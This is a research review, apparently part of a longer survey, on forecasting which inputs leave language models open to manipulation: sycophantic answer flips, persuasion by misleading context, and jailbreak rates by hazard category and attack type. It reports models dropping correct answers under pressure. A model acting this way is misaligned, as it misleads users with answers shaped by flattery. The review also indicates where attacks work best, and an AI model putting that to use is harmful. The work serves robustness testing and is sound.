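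Under the threshold model, the ratio of margin to sensitivity should predict flips better than the margin alone when a manipulation pushes some inputs harder than others. However, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari estimated each sentence's sensitivity from the same paraphrases they used to test the forecast. Their score of 0.91 therefore shows that the ratio summarises observed flips well, but the score might be lower on new paraphrases. They report no score for the margin alone, so the benefit of dividing by sensitivity is unknown.

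### Forecasts with a guarantee

A different line of work makes the sensitivity known by design. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier out of an existing one. The new classifier adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer. If the top answer A appears with probability pA and the runner-up B with probability pB, no change to the input shorter than

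R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the result. R is the certified radius, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations.

The formula follows from a limit on how fast the vote shares can change as the input moves. Shifting the input by a distance r moves the noise distribution by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, A's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and B's rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The two are equal when r = R. With σ = 0.5, an image whose noisy copies split 90 to 10 has a certified radius of 0.64, and one whose copies split 60 to 40 has a radius of 0.13. The difference Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) is again a margin, and it is enough to guarantee an answer because smoothing puts the same upper limit on sensitivity at every input.

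A tester can use the radius R to find safe inputs but not to confirm susceptible ones. A change smaller than R cannot flip the answer, apart from a small chance of error because the tester estimates pA and pB by sampling. A larger change may or may not flip the answer, so an input with a small radius may still resist every attack that anyone tries. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images against any change with a length below 0.5. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of length 0.5 alters each colour value by about a third of one brightness step out of 255.

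Kalita and Singh offer a guarantee that takes less computation and doesn't change the classifier. For each image in a separate set, they measure the largest shift in the scores that any of six mild changes causes, and multiply it by √2. They set a threshold that about 95% of these values stay below. A new image receives a certificate if its margin exceeds the threshold. The chance that an image both gets a certificate and flips is then at most 5%, provided that new images and changes resemble those used to set the threshold. The bound held in all 84 test runs, and only about one certified image in a thousand flipped. On average 23% of images qualified, but for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 only 1.2% did, so few that the 5% bound could not have failed there.

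A tester could set a similar threshold for a misleading hint by measuring its push on a sample of questions. In the threshold model, if the pushes have a standard deviation of 1, 95% of them fall below 3.1, so an answer needs at least 96% confidence to meet the threshold. If the standard deviation is 4, the threshold rises to 8.1 and the required confidence to 99.97%.

### Why persuasive text is not a small perturbation

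Certified radii suit image attacks because the attacker has to keep the change too small for a person to notice. A user who claims that a professor chose option C has no reason to hide the claim. It adds a dozen or more tokens to the prompt, so guarantees about tiny numerical changes don't cover it. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that Gaussian smoothing certifies only a ball with the same radius in every direction. The rewrites available to an attacker are instead a scattered set of sentences.

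The numerical size of a change is also a poor measure of its effect, even for images. In Kalita and Singh's tests on CIFAR-10, JPEG compression changed the pixels half as much as a brightness adjustment, but it flipped 21.7% of predictions while the brightness adjustment flipped 2.8%. In text the mismatch can be worse, since inserting "not" alters one word and reverses a claim. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari measure distance in meaning for this reason, but their method covers only paraphrases, which are supposed to keep the original meaning. It doesn't cover misleading hints, which work by adding meaning.

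The logit margin is easy to apply to language models, because a model choosing between options A to D has a score for each. It is harder to estimate how far a manipulation will shift those scores. Activation steering is closest to the image setting because the steering vector has a known length, but the same vector can shift the scores by different amounts on different inputs.

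## The model's own uncertainty

The logit margin is one measure of how sure a model is of its answer. A tester who cannot see the model's scores can estimate this by running the question many times and comparing the answers, or by asking the model how sure it is. If manipulations mainly flip answers the model was already unsure of, any of these measurements would identify the susceptible inputs before any attack.

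### Four measurements of uncertainty

Token probabilities give a measure of confidence from a single run. A model that must answer A, B, C or D assigns each letter a probability before it writes one, and the probability of the chosen letter serves as its confidence. These probabilities are often too extreme. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) divided the scores of Gemma 3 12B by 3.3 before converting them into probabilities, because this value brought the model's confidence closest to its accuracy. With two options, the division changes the confidence values but not the order in which they rank the questions.

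Entropy over repeated answers needs no access to the scores. The tester runs the clean input many times, notes the share pₖ of runs that end in each answer k, and computes

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

For a yes-or-no question, ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, an 8–2 split gives 0.72 and an even split gives 1. With more than two possible answers, researchers often rescale entropy so that its maximum is still 1, and call the result normalised entropy. Self-consistency is a simpler measure of the same runs. It is the share of runs that give the most common answer, which is 80% for the 8–2 split.

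Stated confidence is the number a model writes when someone asks how sure it is. Any chatbot can supply one, but asking for it can change the behaviour the tester wants to predict. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) gave models several rounds of arguments for a false answer. Asking the models for their confidence along the way made them accept the false answer sooner.

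Token probability and self-consistency can differ widely for a model that reasons before it answers. Suppose that six of its ten chains of thought lead to "yes" and four to "no", and that at the end of each chain the model gives its answer a probability of 99%. Its token probability is then 99% on every run, while its self-consistency is 60%. Token probability is measured after the reasoning has led to an answer, so it doesn't reflect the variation between runs.

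When uncertainty is measured matters as much as which measure is used. Uncertainty on the clean input can be used to predict whether a manipulation will work. Once the manipulation is in the prompt, the same measure reflects the model's confidence in an answer that may already have changed.

### A threshold that moves with the advice

Kumaran and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a model's confidence on a clean input predicts whether its answer will flip. They asked Gemma which of two latitudes belongs to a given city and recorded its confidence in its choice. They then asked again, adding that another language model with a stated accuracy had chosen the other option. This other model was fictitious. In some versions Gemma could see its first answer, and in others they replaced it with "xx".

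When the first answer was hidden and the stated accuracy was between 50% and 70%, Gemma nearly always switched if its confidence was below a certain level and mostly kept its answer if its confidence was above it. An S-shaped curve fitted the switching rates much better than a straight line (R² of 0.96 against 0.69).

| Stated accuracy of the advice | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time | The same confidence in log-odds | Confidence below which an ideal reasoner would switch |
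|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 2.4 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.96 | 3.2 | 0.70 |

In the threshold model from the previous section, the log-odds column gives the typical push of each piece of advice. Advice that is right half the time on a two-way question carries no information, but it still flipped most answers that Gemma held with less than 77% confidence.

The table also shows why there is no general cut-off for a safe level of confidence. Gemma would usually keep an answer it held with 90% confidence if the opposing advice had a stated accuracy of 50%, and usually change it if the stated accuracy was 70%, although the two prompts differ only in that number. Above 70%, Gemma switched almost every time, so its confidence did not help predict which answers would change. Averaged over all stated accuracies, opposing advice changed 85.0% of answers when Gemma could not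 see its first answer and 39.2% when it could.

The curve makes switching look more predictable than it would be for a single question, for two reasons. Each point averages at least 50 questions, which removes most of the scatter a forecaster would face. Some of the switching is also ordinary variation between runs, since Gemma changed its less confident answers more often than its confident ones even when its first answer was hidden and it received no advice.

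### Ten-sample noise in a correlation of 0.47

Someone can manipulate a model without giving it an argument. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether a model's earlier verdicts affect its next one. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for production, whether a forum comment was appropriate or whether a meal was healthy. The earlier conversation contained 5 to 50 verdicts on other items, which were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed. Temkit ran 63 items on 12 models, ten times without history and ten times with each kind and length of history, for 84,088 calls in total. The history changed the majority verdict in 15.3% of comparisons.

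Temkit then sorted the comparisons by the entropy of the ten clean answers.

| Ten clean answers | Comparisons | Size of the average shift | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 6,203 | 4.1 points | 0.15 |
| Slightly mixed (entropy up to 0.72) | 444 | 9.2 points | 0.21 |
| Strongly mixed (entropy above 0.72) | 432 | 13.5 points | 0.36 |

(The effect size here is the average shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts.)

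The most uncertain items shifted about twice as much as the unanimous ones by effect size, and about three times as much in percentage points. Temkit also reports a rank correlation of 0.47 between an item's clean entropy and the absolute size of its shift, but sampling noise alone could produce that correlation.

Even if the history had no effect, only the uncertain items would appear to shift. For an item with a 50% chance of "yes", the share of "yes" answers would differ by about 0.18 on average between two batches of ten runs. An item that always gets the same answer would show no difference. Since 88% of the comparisons involve unanimous clean answers, by a rough calculation, noise alone would produce a rank correlation of 0.7 to 0.8. The observed correlation is lower, probably because the history did shift some items whose clean answers were unanimous.

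The average shifts in the table are better evidence, because Temkit kept the sign of each shift, so random errors in opposite directions cancel. But the comparisons aren't all independent, because all twelve histories for a given model and item share one batch of clean runs. The 432 comparisons in the last row therefore come from about 36 pairs of model and item. A unanimous item can also move in only one direction. And Temkit gives two incompatible accounts of what a negative shift means, so the sizes of the shifts are more reliable than their directions. Uncertain items probably do shift more, but the factor of two or three is imprecise.

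Even taken at face value, the result does not make entropy a good way to choose which items to test. Unanimous items shifted less on average, but there were so many of them that they account for about 72% of the net movement, so a tester who attacked only the items with mixed answers would miss most of it.

Part of the problem is that ten runs give only a coarse estimate of the model's uncertainty. An item with a 3% chance of "no" produces ten straight "yes" answers 74% of the time, which puts it in the same group as an item with almost no chance of "no". Token probabilities could distinguish the two. A person's judgement can't replace repeated runs or token probabilities, since 79% of the comparisons involving items that Temkit had labelled ambiguous fell in the unanimous group.

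### Moral verdicts that change on their own

Rerun noise causes a similar problem in a larger study of moral judgement, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026). The study used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models read each post and blamed the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or declined to give a verdict. Another model then rewrote every post in eleven ways. Trivial edits, such as a remark about the weather, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Persuasive additions, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted", changed 10.8%, and retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%.

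For 200 of the posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each model 15 times on the clean text and computed the normalised entropy of its verdicts. The correlation between this entropy and the flip rate ranged from 0.37 to 0.71, depending on the model. In a stricter test, they computed the entropy from runs 2 to 15 and counted a flip when a verdict differed from the one in run 1, so that one odd clean run couldn't raise both the entropy and the flip rate. The correlations then fell to between 0.23 for GPT-4.1 and 0.49 for DeepSeek V3.

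The stricter test still counts some changes that the rewriting did not cause. If a model's verdict on the clean post varies between runs, its verdict on the rewritten post will often differ from its verdict in run 1 even when the rewriting has no effect. The curves that van Nuenen and Sachdeva fitted can be compared with the disagreement expected from reruns alone.

| Normalised entropy of the clean verdicts | Predicted flip rate after rewriting | Expected disagreement between two clean runs |
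|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15–25% | about 3% |
| 0.40 | 35–55% | 34–44% |

The last column follows from the entropy. A 10–5 split between two verdicts has a normalised entropy of 0.40, and two random runs from such a post disagree 44% of the time. A 12–2–1 split has nearly the same entropy, and two runs disagree 34% of the time. Rerun noise could therefore explain most of the flips on the uncertain posts but only a small part of those on the consistent ones. Entropy predicts how often a verdict will change, but it is much less clear that it predicts susceptibility, the part of the change that the manipulation causes.

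(The comparison may be a little hard on entropy. Rewriting that pushes a model towards the verdict it already favoured makes disagreement rarer, so a real effect on an uncertain post can leave the flip rate unchanged.)

Verdicts that held under trivial changes could still flip under larger ones. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. GPT-4.1, the most consistent model, gave inconsistent verdicts on only 3.9% of posts but had the highest flip rate under persuasive additions, 12.1%. DeepSeek V3 gave inconsistent verdicts on 13.4% of posts and flipped on 10.6%.

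The clean verdict strongly predicted raw flips, and it takes only one run to obtain. Verdicts that blamed nobody changed 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party. Models may be less certain when they blame nobody. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva analyse the verdict and entropy separately, so it is unclear how much entropy would improve predictions for a tester who already knew the verdict.

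### Confident answers that give way

Reasoning models offer a harder test because they tend to be sure of their answer by the time they finish reasoning. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine of them 700 multiple-choice questions in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*. After each correct answer, the model faced eight challenges in random order, including "Are you sure?", an appeal to majority opinion and a suggested wrong answer. GPT-OSS-120B abandoned a correct answer at some point on 30 questions, while Claude 4.5 did so on 347.

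Li and colleagues divided 579 questions, apparently from a single model, into three equal groups by confidence. The confidence scores averaged 93.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

| Confidence | Questions | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 193 | 9.3% |
| Middle third | 193 | 6.7% |
| Highest third | 193 | 6.2% |

The percentages are in the expected order but correspond to only 18, 13 and 12 flips. The gap between the top and bottom groups is 3.1 points with a standard error of 2.7, so it could easily be due to chance. Ranking the questions by these thirds gives an AUROC of about 0.55 for predicting flips. Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.57, but for predicting whether an answer is correct.

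Li and colleagues suggest that writing a long justification makes a model highly confident. The high scores may also be partly due to how they measure confidence. They take the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the phrase "The correct answer: X", where only X depends on the question. If the model is practically certain of the four fixed tokens, the score is the fifth root of the probability of X. An answer with a probability of 0.71 then scores 93.5%, the mean they observed, and one with a probability of 0.24, about what guessing among four options would give, scores 75%, the lowest score they observed. Taking the fifth root would not by itself change the order of the questions, but each fixed token counts as much as the answer, so small variations in how sure the model is of the wording can scramble the order.

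Li and colleagues did not test self-consistency. If a reasoning model's uncertainty leads different chains of thought to different answers, complete reruns might reveal uncertainty that is not visible in the final tokens.

Confidence also failed as a guide for LLM judges, models that developers use to grade other models' output. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose the better reply in each of 100 pairs. When the researchers repeated the question, 2 of the 200 verdicts (1%) changed. When they argued for the reply that the judge had rejected, 49% changed, rising to 74% when the argument was that experts disagreed with the judge.

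The contrast between 1% and 49% is less informative than it seems. Both judges ran at temperature zero, where repeating a judgment can hardly reveal uncertainty, so the experiment does not show that uncertain and certain verdicts are equally easy to overturn. The 49% also depends on arguing against the judge every time. In a second test, Dutta and Moharir chose which reply to support without regard to the judge's verdict, and 19.4% of verdicts changed. About half of those arguments must have supported the verdict already given, so from the 49% alone we would expect a rate near 25%.

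The judges' stated confidence was always between 70 and 100, with a mean of 89, and did not identify the verdicts that would reverse. Disagreement between the two judges was a better predictor. Where they had initially agreed, 43% of verdicts reversed under challenge, compared with 75% for the 17 pairs on which they had disagreed. Flagging those 17 pairs would give a precision of 75%, against a base rate of about 49%, but would catch only about a quarter of the reversals. Both figures are rough because there are so few pairs.

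One model's confidence is a poor guide to another model's susceptibility. Huang and colleagues kept only yes-or-no questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, so that later changes in answers would not simply reflect ambiguous questions. They then tried to persuade six other models of the wrong answer. A robustness score of 100% would mean that no correct answer changed within four rounds of persuasion. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.0% and Llama 3.2 3B scored 4.3%. On medical questions, even GPT-4o-mini scored only 42.9%. The target models' own confidence might have better distinguished the questions on which they could be persuaded, but the researchers did not use it to select questions.

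### An even split between groups can hide certainty

A model that chooses each of two options about half the time may seem undecided, and so easy to push either way. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, tested a related idea by adding matched cues that favoured opposite options. In one of their three tasks, a model must decide whether to save, for example, five young people or six old ones. They measured its choices without a cue, with a sentence favouring the young, and with that sentence reversed to favour the old. Across the three tasks, the cues shifted choice rates by 12 to 18 percentage points on average.

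A model's preference without a cue did little to predict which direction it would be easier to push the model. On two of the tasks, in around 40% of the conditions with no detectable preference, cues moved the model's choices significantly further one way than the other. For example, when given no cue, Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning saved men and women about equally often. Telling it that it was male changed nothing, but telling it that it was female made it save the women in 99% of cases.

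Within each task, the strength of the clean preference explained only 7–12% of the variance in how lopsided the movement was. The direction of the relationship also differed between tasks, so a single rule fitted to both would predict the wrong direction for one of them. Models with stronger preferences tended to move more easily towards the option they already favoured in the life-saving task (a correlation of 0.26), but away from it in BBQ, a test of social stereotypes (−0.37).

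These results limit what a tester can infer from an overall preference, but they do not measure uncertainty about individual questions. Each choice rate pools many questions with different group sizes. Blandfort and colleagues gave each group the larger number equally often, so a model that always saves the larger group will save old people about half the time, even though it may be certain of every answer. With reasoning switched on, models chose the larger group 97% of the time, which makes an even split in the pooled rate a sign of a firm rule to save the larger group.

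### Confidence after misleading context

If the threshold model is right, an operator who sees only the manipulated prompt can't count on low confidence to reveal a flipped answer. Suppose a language model answers a two-way question correctly with 80% confidence, a margin of 1.4 in log-odds. A push of 1.4 towards the wrong answer leaves it at 50–50, but a push of 3.5 leaves it 89% confident in the wrong answer. It is uncertain only when the push roughly matches the margin, and a push of more than twice the margin leaves it more confident in the wrong answer than it was in the right one.

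The judges that Dutta and Moharir tested behaved similarly. Their mean stated confidence was 82 after persuasion, down from 89. Among the reversals that could be compared with human preferences, 64% moved away from what people preferred, so the judges were often highly confident in changes for the worse. Confidence fell in 81% of reversals, and the average drop across all reversals was about five points. A fall from 89 to 84 is easy to overlook, and an operator could detect it only by also asking for the verdict without the persuasion. A drop in confidence would also be a useful warning only if it seldom occurred when the verdict stayed the same, and Dutta and Moharir do not report how often it did.

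Repeated runs can be just as misleading as stated confidence. One of Temkit's forum comments reads "This is the dumbest idea I've ever heard. Who approved this?" Without a history, GPT-4.1 Nano judged the comment inappropriate on all ten runs. With a history of ten earlier verdicts, most of them "no", it judged the comment appropriate on all ten. Entropy was zero both times, so it could not have been used to predict the flip or detect it afterwards. The flip did go against the direction of the history, and people could reasonably disagree about the comment.

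A model's confidence after a manipulation also depends on factors irrelevant to the answer. In experiments by Kumaran and colleagues, showing Gemma its earlier choice raised its confidence in that choice by about 21 points. When they hid the earlier choice and gave opposing advice, Gemma's confidence fell about 30 points below the level the advice justified. A fixed alarm threshold would therefore be too lenient in one layout and too strict in the other. Huang and colleagues also cite work by Fastowski and Kasneci (2024) in which repeated exposure to the same false information could lower a model's uncertainty while moving it away from what it originally knew.

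### When uncertainty helps

Clean-input uncertainty is most useful for predicting flips when the manipulation is moderately strong. A very weak manipulation causes so few real flips that run-to-run variation hides them, and a very strong one flips nearly every answer. At moderate strength, uncertain answers should flip first if the manipulation pushes about equally hard on every question. The advice experiment met that condition unusually well, since every question was about latitude and every prompt used the same sentence with a different number in it.

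The measurement also has to be able to detect doubt. For a model that answers immediately with a letter, token probability requires only one run and distinguishes degrees of certainty that ten samples cannot. For a model that reasons first, complete reruns at the normal temperature are more promising, although none of these studies tests them on reasoning models as a predictor of flips under misleading context. Stated confidence that never drops below 70 and repetition at temperature zero both hide most of the model's uncertainty.

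However the tester measures uncertainty, they should score it against susceptibility rather than raw flips, because a predictor can score well on raw flips by finding questions on which the model changes its answer even without manipulation. They should also estimate the clean rate from a fresh batch of runs. Otherwise, a chance error in the runs used to estimate uncertainty would also affect the measured shift.

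None of these studies reports an AUROC for predicting flips, so it is still unclear how well the model's own uncertainty would predict them. The estimate of 0.55 from the reasoning-model data comes from a setting poorly suited to this signal. By comparison, Gemma's token probabilities separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.88. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the initial confidence and final choice for thousands of questions, which is enough to compute an AUROC for predicting which answers Gemma abandoned.

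## The wording and subject of the input

Measuring a model's uncertainty requires running the model at least once on each input. A tester could skip that run if they could predict from a question's text how easily the model can be manipulated on it. Anyone can sort questions by subject, count their words or look up how famous the people in them are without access to the model.

### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

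For a context c placed before a question q, the persuasion score of Du and colleagues is

ψ(c, q) = Σₐ p(a | c, q) log [p(a | c, q) / p(a | q)]

where p(a | c, q) is the probability of answer a with that context in the prompt, and p(a | q) is the same probability averaged over all contexts. The susceptibility score weights each context's persuasion score by the context's probability p(c):

χ(q) = Σ_c p(c) ψ(c, q)

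Suppose there are only two contexts, equally likely. With the first, a model names Ljubljana as Slovenia's capital 90% of the time and Oz 10% of the time. With the second, it names Ljubljana 30% of the time and Oz 70%. Across both contexts, Ljubljana averages 60% and Oz 40%, so the first context scores 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4) = 0.226. The second scores 0.184, and the question's susceptibility is the average of the two scores, 0.205. If the model instead named Ljubljana 99% of the time with one context and 95% with the other, the susceptibility would be only 0.007.

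Du and colleagues needed 600 contexts per question to estimate the susceptibility score. Because that takes a lot of computation, the score is better treated as the outcome to predict than as a predictor. Their predictor was familiarity, meaning how often an entity (a person, place or thing) appears in a model's training data. They took 122 relations, such as "capital of" and "official language of", from YAGO, a public database of facts. For each relation, they compared 50 real entities with 50 names that GPT-4 had invented. On a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, the real entities had significantly lower susceptibility in 73 of the 122 relations with open questions and in 61 with yes-no questions.

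In Pythia's training data, which is public, the number of times an entity appeared near its answer had a rank correlation of −0.23 with susceptibility, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in ranks. Comparing real names with invented ones is also easier than comparing famous real names with obscure ones, which is what a tester usually has to do. Only 6 of the 600 contexts mentioned any given entity, so the susceptibility score largely reflects how much unrelated sentences affect an answer.

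A follow-up by Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models*, estimates the score from the clean question alone. The method calculates how much the answer would change if the numbers representing the question's words changed very slightly, which is about 70 times faster than sampling contexts. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the estimate had a rank correlation with the sampled score of 0.76 for open questions and 0.47 for yes-no questions. By this measure, well-known entities were just as susceptible as obscure ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the disagreement could be an approximation error, which seems quite possible because the method assumes tiny changes and a whole sentence of context is a large one.

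### When fame protects an answer

Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers usually measure an entity's fame by its Wikipedia page views. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a strong correlation between an entity's Wikipedia popularity and how often it appears in pretraining data, which supports using page views this way.

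*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) argues that a subject's fame matters only when the model's own knowledge is involved. The experiment used 450 factual questions, mostly about creative works, split equally among obscure, moderately well-known and famous subjects. In one condition, a false sentence came directly before the question. In another, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the false sentence was then presented as a new source that contradicted it. The table gives the share of questions on which each model adopted the false answer.

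| Model | False sentence alone: obscure / famous | After the model's own answer: obscure / famous | AUROC of fame after the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 98.7% | 95.3% / 71.7% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% / 98.7% | 94.6% / 71.0% | 0.69 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% / 72.0% | 84.6% / 53.8% | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% / 94.0% | 64.4% / 43.4% | 0.59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% / 97.3% | 96.0% / 94.5% | 0.54 |

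(The AUROCs follow from the rates in the three groups. Exact page views might do slightly better.)

In a regression on the second condition, each one-unit increase in log-popularity (a 2.7-fold increase in page views if the logarithm is natural) cut the odds of following the false sentence by 31–40%, depending on the model. The effect on Gemini was not robust to how Jeripity Venkata counted answers that matched neither source. When nearly every answer flips, a large cut in odds barely changes the flip rate. For example, reducing odds of 19 to 1 by a third lowers the rate only from 95% to 93%. Even a variable with a steep odds ratio can be a weak classifier.

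With the false sentence alone, four of the five models showed almost no gradient with fame. Jeripity Venkata explains this by arguing that the quality of the document decides the outcome when the model has not committed to an answer. A simpler explanation is that these four models followed the sentence on 94–100% of questions, which leaves hardly any variation for fame to predict.

Other models do show a gradient without any earlier answer in the prompt. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 open models prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Seventeen of the models favoured the remembered capital over the one in the prompt clearly more often for countries with more frequently used names. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such effect. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may have learned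 about even obscure countries well enough that fame no longer matters, or that the study's word-frequency measure may not match the training data. If the first explanation is right, fame will become a less useful predictor for simple facts like these.

Fame may also partly reflect whether the model knows the answer. The five models in Jeripity Venkata's study answered only 40–62% of the clean questions correctly. In a version where the prompt merely quoted the model's earlier answer, Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The differences for the other four models were small. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) also reports that answers changed more often under user pressure when the original answer was wrong. The regression on fame doesn't control for correctness, so it can't show how well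 fame would predict which correct answers a model abandons.

### Facts that change over time

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024), cited by Jeripity Venkata, gives evidence that a fact's tendency to change over time predicts persuasion better than its popularity does. The paper tested Llama 2 7B on 2,495 facts that had changed at least once. It measured persuasion with a variant of Du and colleagues' persuasion score that uses whole answers instead of the first token. This score had a correlation of −0.27 with temporality (the number of edits to the fact in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia), −0.10 with popularity and 0.003 with semantic entropy (how much sampled answers differ in meaning).

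The original text gives the popularity correlation as +0.101, not −0.10. Popularity has a negative weight in the same authors' regression, so the plus sign may be a mistake. The correlation is weak either way.

Documents persuaded Llama 2 more often about facts that never change (78.4% of cases) than about facts that do (61.0%), and the two other models in the study showed the same pattern. This is surprising, because one might expect a model that has seen several prime ministers of a country to accept another name easily. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that competing answers in the training data make a new one harder to establish.

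These figures reflect how readily a model uses a document more than how easily someone can mislead it. Half the documents were genuine, and without a document Llama 2 answered only 10–13% of the questions correctly. Most of the persuasion therefore moved the model away from answers that were already wrong. Temporality, popularity and entropy together explained only 14% of the variance in persuasion.

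When Jeripity Venkata included both edit counts and fame in a regression, edit counts were not a significant predictor (p = 0.89). Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the study's questions, which are mostly about stable facts such as who directed a film. The study also counted every edit to an entity's record, whereas Marjanović and colleagues counted only edits to the particular fact. The broader count might have hidden an effect, because a frequently edited record can contain a fact that nobody has ever edited.

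### Phrasing and length

Small changes in wording can matter more than fame and temporality. Fouilhé and colleagues replaced a question about a capital with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", which changed the share of answers Qwen3-14B gave from memory by 95 percentage points. Jeripity Venkata changed the instruction. All five models adopted the document's false claim practically every time when told to answer only from the document, but between 6% (GPT-5.5) and 71% (DeepSeek) of the time when told to use their own knowledge.

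Phrasing effects help a forecaster only if the inputs differ in phrasing. When every question in a test uses the same template, a new template changes the flip rate for the whole set but does not help predict which questions will flip. It can, however, make a forecast fitted on another template inaccurate.

Prompt length is an even less dependable predictor. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted a passage about plant cells between the false statement and the question. With a 128-token passage, Pythia 2.8B gave the false capital 93% of the time, up from 29%. The same amount of filler lowered the rate by up to 28 percentage points in Qwen3 models and 39 in Ministral models. A rule such as "longer prompts are more susceptible" would therefore hold for only some models.

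### Moral disputes and elementary mathematics

The widest differences between subjects come from Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*. They had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to 2,052 MMLU questions, 36 from each of 57 subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, they showed it one of these arguments and asked again. The average flip rate ranged from 17.5% for Qwen3.5-35B to 97.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

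Averaged over the models, subjects ranged from 20.9% to 80.8%.

| Most susceptible subjects | Flip rate | Least susceptible subjects | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral disputes | 80.8% | Elementary mathematics | 20.9% |
| Security studies | 80.6% | High school mathematics | 25.8% |
| Professional law | 74.7% | College mathematics | 30.4% |
| Moral scenarios | 74.1% | College physics | 32.6% |

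Nikeghbal and colleagues suspect that a model can't settle a moral dispute the way it can check a sum, and that plausible arguments for wrong answers are easier to write in law or ethics. In subjects with high flip rates, the models did comply more often with requests to argue for the wrong answer.

A question's subject is a modest predictor, but one of the better ones that need no access to the model. A rough calculation from the published rates gives an AUROC of about 0.64 for ranking questions by subject alone and then challenging a randomly chosen model. The ranking may not transfer to other kinds of pressure or other models. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) reports no consistent pattern across three models in the association between topic and keeping a correct answer.

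The length of the argument made little difference on average. One-sentence arguments flipped 48.4% of answers and ten-sentence arguments flipped 50.2%. Longer arguments raised the rate by about ten points in two of the smaller Qwen models and changed it by less than four points in the other five models. First answers also tended to be longer and more hedged on questions where the model later flipped. Measuring those features requires running the model, and Nikeghbal and colleagues report that the differences are significant but don't report how accurately they predict a flip.

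### Hazards and attack types

For jailbreaks, the closest equivalent to a subject is the type of harm a request involves. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of eleven hazard categories. They sent each request plainly and then with eleven known attacks. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1% for the plain requests to 18.7% with the attacks.

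| Hazard | Unsafe when asked plainly | Unsafe under attack | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.6% | 16.7% | +15.1 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.7% | 17.9% | +14.2 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.2% | 14.8% | +9.6 |
| Intellectual property | 14.1% | 22.7% | +8.6 |
| Hate | 17.7% | 21.8% | +4.1 |
| Sexual content | 20.3% | 17.7% | −2.6 |

Under attack, the rate of unsafe responses was between 14.8% and 22.7% in all eleven hazard categories. Ranking requests by category predicts unsafe responses with an AUROC of only 0.55, and even that figure comes from testing the ranking on the same data used to set it. The order of the categories also depends heavily on which outcome is measured. Requests about violent crime had one of the lower unsafe rates under attack, but their rate rose the most over the plain request, so they were the most susceptible to manipulation. This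 is partly because models nearly always refused the plain requests, which left more refusals to overturn.

Outcomes differed more by type of attack. Average unsafe rates ranged from 12.0% to 35.7% across attack categories and were highest for role-play and template attacks.

All of these rates depend on an automated judge. On responses labelled by people, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The 37.9% rate can't apply to the benchmark as a whole, because false alarms alone would put every category's measured rate near 38% or higher. The judge probably does better on plain refusals than on the labelled set, but errors that vary by hazard could still produce differences of a few points between categories.

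### Inputs, models and manipulations compared

Nikeghbal and colleagues attributed 76.7% of the variation in their flip rates to the challenged model, 12.0% to the model that wrote the argument and 9.3% to the subject. They used average flip rates for whole subjects, so these figures don't show how much individual questions within a subject differ. A tester who has already chosen a model can ignore the 76.7%, since differences between models don't help to rank one model's inputs.

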